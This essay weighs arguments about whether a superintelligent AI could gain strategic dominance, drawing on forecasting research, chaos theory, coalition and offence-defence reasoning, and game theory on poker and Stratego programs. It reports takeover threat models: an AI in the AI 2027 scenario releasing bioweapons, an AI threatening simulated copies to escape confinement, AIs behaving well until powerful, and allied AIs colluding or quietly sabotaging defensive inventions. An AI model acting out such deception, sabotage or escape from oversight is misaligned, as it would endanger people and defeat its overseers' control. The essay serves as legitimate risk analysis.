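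How far ahead skill still helps therefore depends on the forecaster, and people may not be close to the limit. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* adds that the superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than their rivals, since some spent only a few hours a day across many questions. Small improvements in method may therefore extend the useful range considerably. Weather forecasting was once mostly guesswork too, until forecasters learned from meteorological theory which signs to look for.

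Even so, 300 days is less than a year, and tripling it would give less than three years. The superforecasters' record is also compatible with the essay's main claim, because Barak and Edelman expect AI to be very useful over medium time horizons and would let human leaders use it. Their opponents need to show either that an AI could predict much further ahead than people with AI advisers, or that it could win without doing so. Kahneman and Klein's work supports the second possibility, since they class war and poker as domains where skill is real although much remains uncertain. The best moves in such domains reliably improve a player's chances, even though he can't predict the outcome.

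### The Swedish conscripts

Barak and Edelman look for the same pattern in human careers. They argue that if long-range decisions rewarded the kind of intelligence that AI would have in abundance, company bosses and political leaders should be among the people who have the most of it. Their figures come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which linked the careers of Swedish men to the tests they had taken for military service, mostly at 18. The written test covers skills including problem solving and verbal, numerical and spatial reasoning, and the army scores it from 1 to 9.

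| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average, as Barak and Edelman give them |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
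| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Dal Bó and colleagues put mayors and members of parliament slightly higher, at 0.68 and 0.84 standard deviations. The essay seems to have converted the scores by treating 5 as the exact average and each point as half a standard deviation. The difference hardly affects the comparison, since doctors lead the heads of large firms by roughly a third of a standard deviation either way.

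These figures are good evidence that Swedish companies and parties don't choose leaders mainly for the kind of reasoning the test measures. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, a second study of the conscripts by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, suggests that qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility also matter. The median head of a company with over 10 billion kronor in assets was above 83 per cent of the population in cognitive ability, but above 92 per cent in a psychologist's rating of such qualities. That rating had nearly twice the weight of cognitive ability in predicting who would become a chief executive. The study also found that the traits it measured, including height, explained little of the differences in policy and performance between chief executives. That result helps Barak and Edelman more than the table does, because it concerns what leaders achieve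 rather than who gets the job.

The figures don't show that a long horizon is the reason. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, even though larger firms involve more people and greater complexity, which the essay counts as a longer horizon. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that firms may have to trade intelligence against some other quality, such as charisma, which would produce the same pattern even if intelligence were very useful for strategy. An AI's developers might not face the same trade-off.

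The test also can't distinguish among the top 4 per cent of people, who all get the highest mark, 9. Barak and Edelman say that if intelligence were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. But a group drawn entirely from that 0.1 per cent would average 9, which the essay's conversion would turn into only two standard deviations. Real leaders score well below that, so the point about hiring stands, but the data can't show how much extra intelligence would help at the upper end of the human range, and they include nobody above that range.

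### Ceilings from chaos

Barak and Edelman use "chaotic" loosely, for systems too sensitive and complicated to forecast far ahead. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, start from the strict meaning, a system in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an initial error e₀ grows by a factor of about 2.7 in every period τ, known as the Lyapunov time, then after time t it is

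e(t) = e₀ × exp(t/τ).

A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E, which happens at

T = τ × ln(E/e₀).

How far ahead a chaotic system can be forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so measuring the starting point a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 14 Lyapunov times. Some uncertainty always remains, because instruments are imperfect and quantum mechanics limits precision at the atomic scale. No intelligence can therefore make certain forecasts, however much computing power it has, and this limits any skill that depends on them. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, a weather simulation does worse than the historical averages for the place.

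Such a limit still allows coarse prediction. In simpler chaotic systems, the long-run statistics are predictable even when particular events are not, and a superintelligence might be better than people at finding those statistics. In more complicated systems, the statistics also shift unpredictably. Chaos also matters less when the Lyapunov time is long. The slow churning of rock in the earth's mantle may be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is probably over 100,000 years, so the chaos is irrelevant for human purposes.

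The brain is the most interesting system for strategy. The AI Impacts page, also written mainly by Heninger and Johnson, puts the Lyapunov time for chaos in neurons at typically less than a second. Even a million times more precision would then add less than 14 seconds to a forecast of exactly what those neurons will do. Of the AI safety arguments that this might affect, the page concludes that the two most affected are about how far ability could rise above the human level and about copying a brain in software.

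Other items on the list follow from those two. An AI that can't simulate a person can't test a thousand sentences on the simulation and pick the one that works. It also can't credibly threaten to torture exact copies of someone, a threat people have proposed as a way for an AI to talk its way out of confinement. Deals between agents who never communicate would become harder, because each has to predict that the other will keep its side. According to the page, though, chaos would not rule out speeding up someone's thinking by predicting what each neuron is about to do, because that would need only very short forecasts.

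AI Impacts anticipates the objection that this argument would rule out the predictions people make about one another every day. It answers that the relevant parts of a brain may not behave chaotically, that chaotic parts may have stable statistics, and that people can use their own brains as models of other people's. These answers are reasonable, but they allow for coarse prediction, which is enough for a manipulator who can approach many people.

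Barak and Edelman are sceptical about manipulation for a different reason. They point out that intelligence is little help in persuading a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. That is true of a single encounter, but people still decide where the dog sleeps and whether it has puppies, mostly without having to persuade it.

### Does the argument rule out human success as well?

Barak and Edelman claim that people and AIs face the same limit on prediction and rely on the same rules of thumb beyond it. The most common reply to arguments from chaos is that they would apply equally to people, who have nevertheless carried out long plans, such as travelling to the moon and living through winters in Antarctica. This reply works against the claim that chaos makes long-range planning impossible, but Barak and Edelman's claim is weaker than that.

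That protects people only if they have already found most of the useful regularities in the world, or can find them with short-term AI as fast as a hostile AI could. Nobody has shown this, and it is hard to see how anyone could when people still expect to discover so much. AI Impacts agrees with much of the essay but thinks its conclusion is probably wrong, for a related reason. People are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and finding the best rules of thumb for a chaotic system may itself take great skill. AI Impacts thinks the argument shows that the AI's advantage would be smaller than one might expect, but not that it would be close to zero.

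The moon landings also show that much of a plan lasting years can consist of short-term goals in Barak and Edelman's sense, since engineers could test an engine or a heat shield beforehand. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman describe what a takeover might require, including companies that earn large sums, successful election campaigns in several countries and undetected laboratories. Earnings are easy to check along the way, and an election has a result within months, but an agent may not learn that its secrecy has failed until it is too late. The essay's argument is therefore less reassuring the more of a plan for dominance can be tested in stages, as the moon programme was.

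A second reply is that an agent can choose plans that don't rely on unpredictable things. For example, a good pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path becomes impossible to predict. AI Impacts accepts this, and suggests that any intelligent planner will tend to reduce the chaos around it, as people do when they replace a wild forest with rows of identical trees. But opponents in a conflict, unlike trees, can resist and have a reason to keep things unpredictable. A plan simple enough to survive surprises may also be easier for them to recognise. The reply is strongest when the agent can simplify the situation before anyone notices a conflict.

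Another reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one instance in which an elaborate strategy gives it a significant advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that there is none. They don't have to show that much, because they say at the outset that they are claiming likelihood, not proof. One advantage also wouldn't be enough for strategic dominance unless the AI could use it to get its way elsewhere. An AI that could forecast the price of copper five years ahead would become rich, but governments could still tax it or seize its assets. The objection is more serious for a domain such as weapons research, where a single lead might be enough for dominance. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at that kind of research, so their argument about horizons is not reassuring there.

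### What would count as a test

The essay dates from 2022, so nobody has had time to carry out a ten-year strategy and judge the result. Epoch AI's trial of six models on Epoch's own work is evidence of how capable those models are, but testing the essay's claim would require comparing their engineering with their strategy, which the trial does not do. An agent that completes a task lasting hours or days shows skill at short-term goals rather than at strategy over years, and forecasting tournaments usually settle their questions within about a year. Putting an AI in charge of a small shop comes closer, but the trial lasts only a few months and the owner can read the accounts every week.

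A direct test would need many firms, since one success or failure is weak evidence of a leader's ability. Barak and Edelman cite Steve Jobs, who had very different results at Apple and at NeXT, and Jack Welch of General Electric, whose record people still dispute. They also propose much quicker research on how noise affects reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. Researchers could train larger and smaller models on the same task, then make the task noisier and the horizon longer. If the essay is right, the larger models' advantage should shrink towards zero.

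## The case that coalitions and defenders can stop a stronger agent

Even if the experiment instead showed that larger models keep their advantage no matter how noisy the task or how long the horizon, that advantage wouldn't guarantee dominance if everyone with a reason to resist could combine against the agent.

### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters, and that intelligence is a poor guide to it. People today have much the same brains and bodies as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they know more and have better tools. AI is another such tool, so they compare an AI with people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent.

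Chess is an apparent counterexample, since a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the engine. "AI as Normal Technology" attributes this to speed, which it argues matters in few real tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and keep control of the rest. In many other areas, the paper argues, human performance is already close to the best possible. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

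Speed seems to matter more than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. Few steps in politics or business need fast reactions, but a side that gets through a year of planning in a week can act before its opponents have met to discuss the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a plan takes just as long to carry out, whoever made it. That delay helps the opponents only if they notice the action while it is under way.

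Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps: an AI gains power as its capabilities grow, and then it uses that power against people. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they work on giving the AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to grow indefinitely, but they want to stop them from turning into power. Their methods are mostly ordinary engineering, such as limiting each system's access to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and having simpler, more reliable systems watch the more capable ones. They also expect organisations to test an AI on minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

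An AI that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, including being able to examine the model's internals. They admit that the value of examining the internals depends on how well researchers learn to interpret them.

Their analysis leaves out military AI. This is a large gap where dominance is concerned, because armed force is the most obvious way to achieve it. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and they would lose much of their confidence that institutions will adapt if it took only two or three years.

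### What thinking cannot replace

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives another reason why a clever agent might stay weak. A chess program can see the whole position, but much of the information that matters in the economy is in the heads and private files of millions of people. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which workers can't put into words. Lee thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from chess. Bostrom, for example, observed that a good chess engine needed only a special-purpose algorithm, and speculated that some surprisingly simple algorithm might also produce general reasoning.

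An AI could ask people for the information it needs. In the comments at Understanding AI, a commenter who is apparently Lee grants this but doubts that the AI would learn much faster than a human would. If a stranger starts asking a company's staff oddly specific questions, the company will probably notice and tell the staff to stop answering. Another reply gives the example of a rocket. A million AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could design one much sooner than human engineers, but somebody would still have to build and test it. No computer can simulate a launch atom by atom, so every simulation makes simplifications, and only a real test shows whether they were right. A supplier may also deliver a part that doesn't match its specification.

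A reader objected that engineers build new skyscrapers without first watching several fall down, because they have data from past projects. An AI could still run tests, as long as it needed few enough and ran them quickly enough to stay ahead of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly think that the hard part of building custom organisms is understanding the language of DNA and RNA, more than making the tools. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* disputes this. How far thought can replace experiment probably varies widely between fields. Skyscrapers are a favourable case because engineers can learn from a long record of similar buildings, whereas there is no comparable record of attempts to take over the world.

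An AI can produce designs by thinking more easily than it can form relationships that way. The replies maintain that people are most easily persuaded by those they trust, and that talking face to face works better than a phone call, which works better than text. An AI "starts off with no friends" and can't meet anyone in person. But a reader pointed out that fraudsters regularly fool large organisations by email. An official may also trust an assistant they have consulted every day for years, so this argument gets weaker as people use AI more.

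Lee expects a pluralistic, competitive economy not too different from today's, and no "singleton", a single agent that takes over the world. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam presents the same two outcomes as a choice between relying for safety on the impeccable design of one AI and relying on billions of people having capable AIs that check one another.

### When both sides have AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tested this idea against a detailed scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others wrote the scenario, AI 2027. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. Kokotajlo reprinted Buterin's essay with his own comments in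 *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025).

Buterin accepts the earlier part of the story for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

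He works this out roughly for disease. An outbreak dies out when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people at once that they are infected by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If the effects multiply, the total reduction is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

With the defences in place, a disease that would otherwise spread from each person to 15 others would spread to about 0.8 on average and die out. The factors behind this figure are guesses, and a designer who knew about the defences would look for a germ that could evade them. But Buterin's argument doesn't require a perfect defence. An AI that already has a strong position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would even partly fail might deter it from attacking.

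Buterin says his countermeasures work only if local authorities outside Consensus-1's control run physical security, Consensus-1 can't hack every defence at once, and it doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold.

He is much more optimistic than most specialists about defending against hacking. At first, an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws. Once such tools are widely available, developers can run them on their own code and fix what they find before release. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed couldn't write secure code for critical systems, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as described in the scenario. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that only the attacker has such powers, but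 it doesn't help if the copies that could write the secure code work for the attacker.

Buterin wants each person to have a loyal AI, running on their own device, that warns them about manipulation. It could be useful even if it were slightly less intelligent than the manipulator. The scenario's timetable is too short to equip everybody, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the main decisions. Yudkowsky replied that defences don't appear just because they are possible. He asked where people could find an AI to talk others out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one beforehand.

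### The common argument

In each of these cases, an agent that seeks to dominate must overcome everyone who has a reason to resist, and those people will have AI too, perhaps only slightly worse than the agent's own. They also know what they are defending and can change it. A company, for example, can search all of its code for flaws, while an attacker may see little of it. An agent could therefore be stronger than any one of its rivals but not stronger than all of them combined.

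Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks someone into revealing a password, to show how much defenders can do by protecting the systems they control. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so restrictions on the model do little. Mail filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the attack whoever wrote the message. The same defences would work against an AI acting for itself, and AI can improve them. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software for flaws.

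They call the broader policy resilience, which means preparing society to absorb unforeseen shocks. They think confining powerful AI to a few organisations would undermine resilience, because many systems would then depend on the same model and share its weaknesses, just as Microsoft Windows computers shared the weaknesses that let worms spread among them in the 2000s. They acknowledge that one part of this policy, spreading capable AI widely, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared.

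### Whose side the other AIs take

Karnofsky's argument from numbers treats all the AIs as one side. In Cold Takes, he agrees that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI, but he thinks it fails if the AIs have their own goals and are willing to work together, however many companies own them. He compares the AIs to a population before a revolution, which avoids isolated, hopeless attacks until it sees a chance to act together. The AIs that people had counted on for defence could join the revolt.

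The AIs might not need to revolt openly. Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's reprint, pointed out that AIs would also produce the defensive inventions in Buterin's essay. If the best AIs were allied with each other, they could withhold any invention that would hinder them, or produce a poor version of it. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought people might detect this by asking human experts for their fifty best ideas and checking whether the AI had left out a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that a company that already trusted its AI would infer much from such an omission.

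Davidson also asked why the AIs would make deals only with one another. A single AI that sided with people could expose all the rest, and people can back their promises with courts and contracts. AIs plotting to break the law can't use those, and their plotting gives them reason to distrust one another. Lukas Finnveden replied that people probably wouldn't offer a large enough share of future resources, and that beyond some level of AI ability, people couldn't tell which AI was telling the truth. Davidson accepted that very capable AIs would eventually make useful deals while people might not. He still thought an offer could come from just a few people, and that an AI might settle for a modest share if it valued each further gain less than the last.

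This exchange weakens Karnofsky's answer but doesn't refute it. AIs don't have a common interest just because they all came from machine learning, just as people don't have one because they are all human. But AIs that developers train with similar methods on similar data might share goals, or at least find it easier to deal with each other than with people. The coalition argument includes the other AIs among the defenders, and Karnofsky is right that this has to be shown.

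### How far behind the defenders can be

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that a friendly rival AI could prepare against any particular attack, but he expects none to exist by the time one is needed, because the leading companies will have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business. He also thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large for defenders to overcome, since the stronger AI might find a strategy they had missed. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier and at least one had a trustworthy AI, but he fears that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

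Davidson thought a six-month gap would be fine if taking over required years of physical construction, as building the defences would. Slow construction helps the defenders only if it also slows the attacker. The two men may mean different things by a lead. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its pursuer if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

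Buterin drew a related distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. With faster than exponential growth, a small lead widens. Suppose, for example, that an AI's rate of growth is proportional to the square of its capability x. Starting from x₀, in suitable units of time, it reaches

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t).

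If two AIs grow hyperbolically, one starting at 1 and the other at 1.1, the second will be at about 9.2 when the first reaches 5, and at 110 when the first reaches 10. A lead of 10 per cent will have become 11 to 1. Buterin's worst case is a sudden step, in which whoever finds some powerful improvement first uses it to find all the others. He acknowledges that his case for defence therefore depends on nobody getting that far ahead. He wants superintelligence to come more slowly, and technology to spread widely enough to keep a balance.

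### Combining in time, and the price of defence

A rough inequality puts these disagreements in one place. Let A be the agent's resources and R the resources of everyone else who has a reason to resist. Let f be the fraction of R that they bring together before it is too late, and c the amount an attacker must spend to overcome one unit of spending on defence, usually called the offence-defence balance. The agent prevails if

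A > c × f × R.

Suppose the agent has 40 per cent of the world's resources and the others have 60. If attack and defence take equal resources and everyone combines, the agent falls short, 40 against 60. If the others combine only half of their resources in time, the agent wins, 40 against 30. But if overcoming a defence takes twice the resources needed to build it, that half is enough to stop the agent. Karnofsky worries that some of the others' resources could end up on the agent's side. If AIs that make up 20 of the others' 60 joined the agent, it would have 60 against 40.

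The outcome therefore depends partly on whether the others combine in time. Weaker states have sometimes allied against a stronger one, but not always, and an AI's opponents would first have to recognise the danger. Kokotajlo expects the leading AI to have the trust of its company and the US government right up to the attack. In that case, f could be close to zero even though nearly everyone had a reason to resist.

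The other question is whether defence takes fewer resources than attack. Buterin's best example is software, where a developer can repair a flaw once for every user. Kokotajlo thinks attack generally has the advantage with AI, and he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because putting everyone in body armour isn't feasible. He also distinguishes surviving a surprise attack from winning the war that follows. France might protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers and still face a robot army built by the combined industries of the United States and China. The attacker also chooses where to strike, so the relevant value of c is the one for the weakest defence. Buterin concedes that his measures against disease don't cover mosquito-sized drones.

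## When a player can win without a model of its opponents

Comparing an agent's resources with those of everyone who combines against it treats the struggle as having two sides. For contests that really are two-sided, game theory shows exactly how well a player can do without predicting the opponent.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

Suppose A and B each show one side of a coin. If both show heads, B pays A 3 dollars, and if both show tails, B pays A 1 dollar. If the sides differ, A pays B 2 dollars. If A always shows the same side, B can always show the other, and A loses 2 dollars every round. A does much better by choosing at random and showing heads three times in eight. When B shows heads, A's average result is then

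3/8 × 3 − 5/8 × 2 = −1/8,

and when B shows tails, it is

−3/8 × 2 + 5/8 × 1 = −1/8.

A therefore loses an average of an eighth of a dollar per round whatever B does, even if B knows the odds A is using. B can guarantee an average gain of at least that much by also showing heads three times in eight.

The figure of −1/8 is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-sided contest has a value v. If u(x, y) is A's average payoff when A uses the randomised strategy x and B uses y, then

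max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v.

The first expression is the most A can guarantee itself if B learns A's odds before choosing. The second is the least B can hold A to if A learns B's odds first. Since the two are equal, a player gains nothing by learning a maximin opponent's odds in advance. In a two-sided contest, a pair of maximin strategies is also an equilibrium.

B wins the coin game without a model of A, but only because the payments favour B. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states the guarantee for balanced games, where it ensures only that an equilibrium player does not lose on average. To do better than break even with an equilibrium strategy, an agent needs either a stronger starting position or opponents who make mistakes.

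The guarantee also holds only on average. If both players use their maximin odds, B loses money in 34 rounds out of 64 and comes out ahead only over many rounds. In a struggle that happens once, v is the probability of success if success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Strategic dominance has to be reliable, so it requires a v close to 1.

### Games in which mistakes cost something

Rock-paper-scissors has a value of zero, and a player who picks among the three signs at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, because no choice of sign is a mistake against him. Against someone who always plays rock, he wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and draws the rest. A player with even a coarse model of the opponent would do better. If the opponent plays rock half the time and each of the other signs a quarter of the time, a player who always plays paper gains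 an average of 0.25 points a round.

If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth sign that lost to the other three, a maximin player would never show it. An opponent who showed it one time in ten would lose an average of 0.1 points a round to a player who chose among the other three at random with equal probability. That player wouldn't need to know when the opponent would make this mistake, or even that the opponent ever made it.

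Poker resembles the game with the fourth sign. Someone who calls a large bet with a hopeless hand, or folds an excellent one, loses money to an equilibrium strategy that uses no information about him. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with a small game tree. An AI chooses between two branches, and a human opponent then chooses the outcome. The AI picks the branch where its worst outcome is 3, but the human blunders and the AI gets 7. The AI forecast the human's choice incorrectly and scored higher than it had forecast, as a chess engine does when a novice blunders.

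### Learning from results alone

A player who meets the same opponent many times can do better than the maximin guarantee without forecasting any particular move. The usual measure is regret, the player's average loss minus the average loss of the single strategy that would have done best over the same rounds. An algorithm called Hedge, which Bakhtin and colleagues credit to Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) and Freund and Schapire (1997), can keep regret low. It starts by giving every strategy equal weight. After each round, it multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η sets the speed of learning. It then picks the next strategy at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

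If every loss lies between 0 and 1 and η is √(8 ln N / T), the average regret over T rounds is at most

√(ln N / (2T)),

however the opponent behaves. The proof follows the sum of the weights. The sum can't fall below the weight of the best strategy, yet it shrinks in each round almost in step with the learner's own expected loss. Putting the two facts together shows that total regret is at most ln N/η + ηT/8, and the chosen η makes the two terms equal. For 1,000 strategies and 10,000 rounds, the average comes to about 0.019. Even a million strategies would raise it only to about 0.026.

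In rock-paper-scissors, the bound implies that over 10,000 rounds the learner would gain at least about 0.235 a round against the opponent who plays rock half the time, without being told about his habit. The weights coarsely record what would have worked against him, but they don't indicate which sign he will play next. Low regret does not require accurate forecasts, so Foster and Young's theorem that some players never learn to predict each other does not rule out low regret.

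The guarantee requires repeated play. With 1,000 strategies, the bound for a single round is about 1.9, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 350 rounds. The learner must also find out after each round what every other strategy would have lost. In a war, a player can't repeat the same conflict hundreds of times or see how the rejected plans would have turned out. The comparison also holds the opponent's moves fixed, although a different strategy might have provoked different replies.

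A computer can partly avoid this problem by playing against itself. When both players in a two-sided contest keep their average regret low, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, so the computer can do the repetition before the real contest begins. The method is only as good as the simulator, and it is much easier to build a good simulator of poker than of politics.

### How much more complex a predictor has to be

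An equilibrium player usually has to randomise, and a cleverer opponent might find a pattern in its supposedly random choices. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath 1991, journal version 1993) analyses how much more complex the opponent would have to be to profit from this. In its two-player, infinitely repeated games, each player chooses, possibly at random, a finite automaton to play for it. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its action, and the opponent's action then determines its next state. The number of states measures the strategy's complexity.

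Suppose A's automata have n states and B's have a larger number, Q(n). Ben-Porath proved that if ln Q(n)/n tends to zero as n grows, the value of the restricted game tends to the value of a single round of the ordinary game. So even if B's automata have n^100 states, the advantage from the extra states vanishes as n grows.

In the proof, A draws n actions at random using his maximin probabilities and builds an automaton that repeats this list and ignores B. At the start of each new pass through the list, everything B has learned must be stored in his automaton's current state. Because the list is random, B's chance of doing noticeably better than the game's value over the next n rounds from any given state shrinks exponentially with n. B's automaton has Q(n) possible states, so the chance that at least one of them lets him do this is at most Q(n) times as large, and it still vanishes unless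 Q(n) grows exponentially.

A sufficiently large automaton does win. It can play so as to identify which of A's automata it is facing, and then give the best reply to each action. In Ben-Porath's construction, this takes

n^2 × n^(hn) × k^n

states, where k is the number of A's actions and h the number of B's. In the coin game with n = 10, that is about 10^25 states for B against 10 for A. It would reduce A from losing an eighth of a dollar a round to losing at least 2 dollars, the best he can secure without randomising.

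These numbers exaggerate how safe a real machine is. A computer with b bits of memory has 2^b states, so an opponent needs little more than 1,000 bits to store a repeating list of 1,000 coin choices and exploit it from the second pass on. To be safe, a player should draw fresh choices from physical noise and never repeat a list. The opponent then has no pattern to exploit, so the minimax guarantee holds however complex the opponent is.

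The result shows that better prediction isn't always enough to gain an advantage. In a balanced game, a weak player who randomises properly may still lose, but even a much more intelligent opponent has no advantage over him on average. The opponent has to get its advantage from something else, such as the weak player's mistakes in a more complicated game.

### Poker and Stratego

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, showed in January 2017 how much a player can gain from such mistakes. It played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days against four of the best professionals. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, it finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead. That is nearly $15 a hand, or 14.7% of the larger compulsory bet.

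*Libratus* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a program with three parts. The first solved a simplified version of the game in advance to produce a blueprint for the overall strategy. The second worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of each hand during play. The third extended the blueprint based on how opponents behaved. Libratus therefore used some information about its opponents, but it did so to find and repair weaknesses in its own strategy, not to forecast what a given professional would do next.

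Stratego is a harder test because much more is hidden. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's rank is revealed only in battle. A player can arrange the pieces in over 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em. DeepNash, the system in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), used self-play to seek an approximate equilibrium and reached the level of human experts.

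Three years later, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) went well beyond that in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* with Ataraxos, a system that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The series lasted three weeks to give Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. If the games were independent and the players equal, the probability of a result at least this lopsided in Ataraxos's favour would be about 0.00026. The games weren't independent, since Niemeijer could change his approach, but that should have helped him. At the world championship that summer, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

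Ataraxos does contain an opponent model in the broad sense, a network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces from the play so far. But the network was trained on games Ataraxos played against itself, so its estimates fit an opponent who plays as Ataraxos would. To choose a move, the program samples likely arrangements of the hidden pieces and plays out its candidate moves, using its own network to choose for both sides. Niemeijer presumably played quite differently, which hurt him more than it hurt Ataraxos.

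The method also works in real time. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors to play an online strategy game in which much of the map is hidden. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. These are clear victories, but the humans still won about a quarter of the games in one match and more than a third in the other, so an agent with this record could not be relied on to win a struggle that allowed no second attempt.

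### Why a third player spoils the guarantee

In a contest with more than two players, the maximin guarantee still holds, but it may be worth nothing. Suppose three people divide a dollar by majority vote. Whatever one of them proposes, the other two can vote to split the whole dollar between themselves, so none of them can guarantee himself anything. Each player's share depends on whom the others side with.

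Equilibrium strategies also lose their protection when there are more than two players. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* gives the example of players who each want to stand as far as possible from the others on a ring. They can space themselves equally in infinitely many ways, each of which is an equilibrium. If each player works out a different one and takes his place in it, they will probably end up unevenly spaced. Computing an equilibrium therefore doesn't help a player unless he also knows which one the others are using. This doesn't matter in a two-sided contest, because any maximin strategy for one side does equally well against any maximin strategy for the other.

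Brown and Sandholm gave up on a theoretical guarantee when they built Pluribus for six-player poker, and aimed only to beat people in practice. According to Carnegie Mellon University, 13 professionals who had each won over a million dollars took turns against it, five at a time, for 10,000 hands. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths, which puts the result just under two standard errors above zero. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* reports that in another experiment, a single professional played against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

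The poker program Pluribus won at six-player poker without a guarantee that its strategy would win, so a player doesn't need one to beat several opponents. But Pluribus had little need to find or keep partners. Six-player poker is unusual among many-sided contests because its rules forbid collusion and one player can rarely gain by helping another.

### A partner's mistakes

Carroll and colleagues pair their competitive game tree with a cooperative one, in which the human and the AI receive the same payoff. The AI chooses the branch that leads to a payoff of 8 if its partner plays well, but the human picks the wrong option and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. Unexpected mistakes help the AI when an opponent makes them but can ruin its plan when a partner does.

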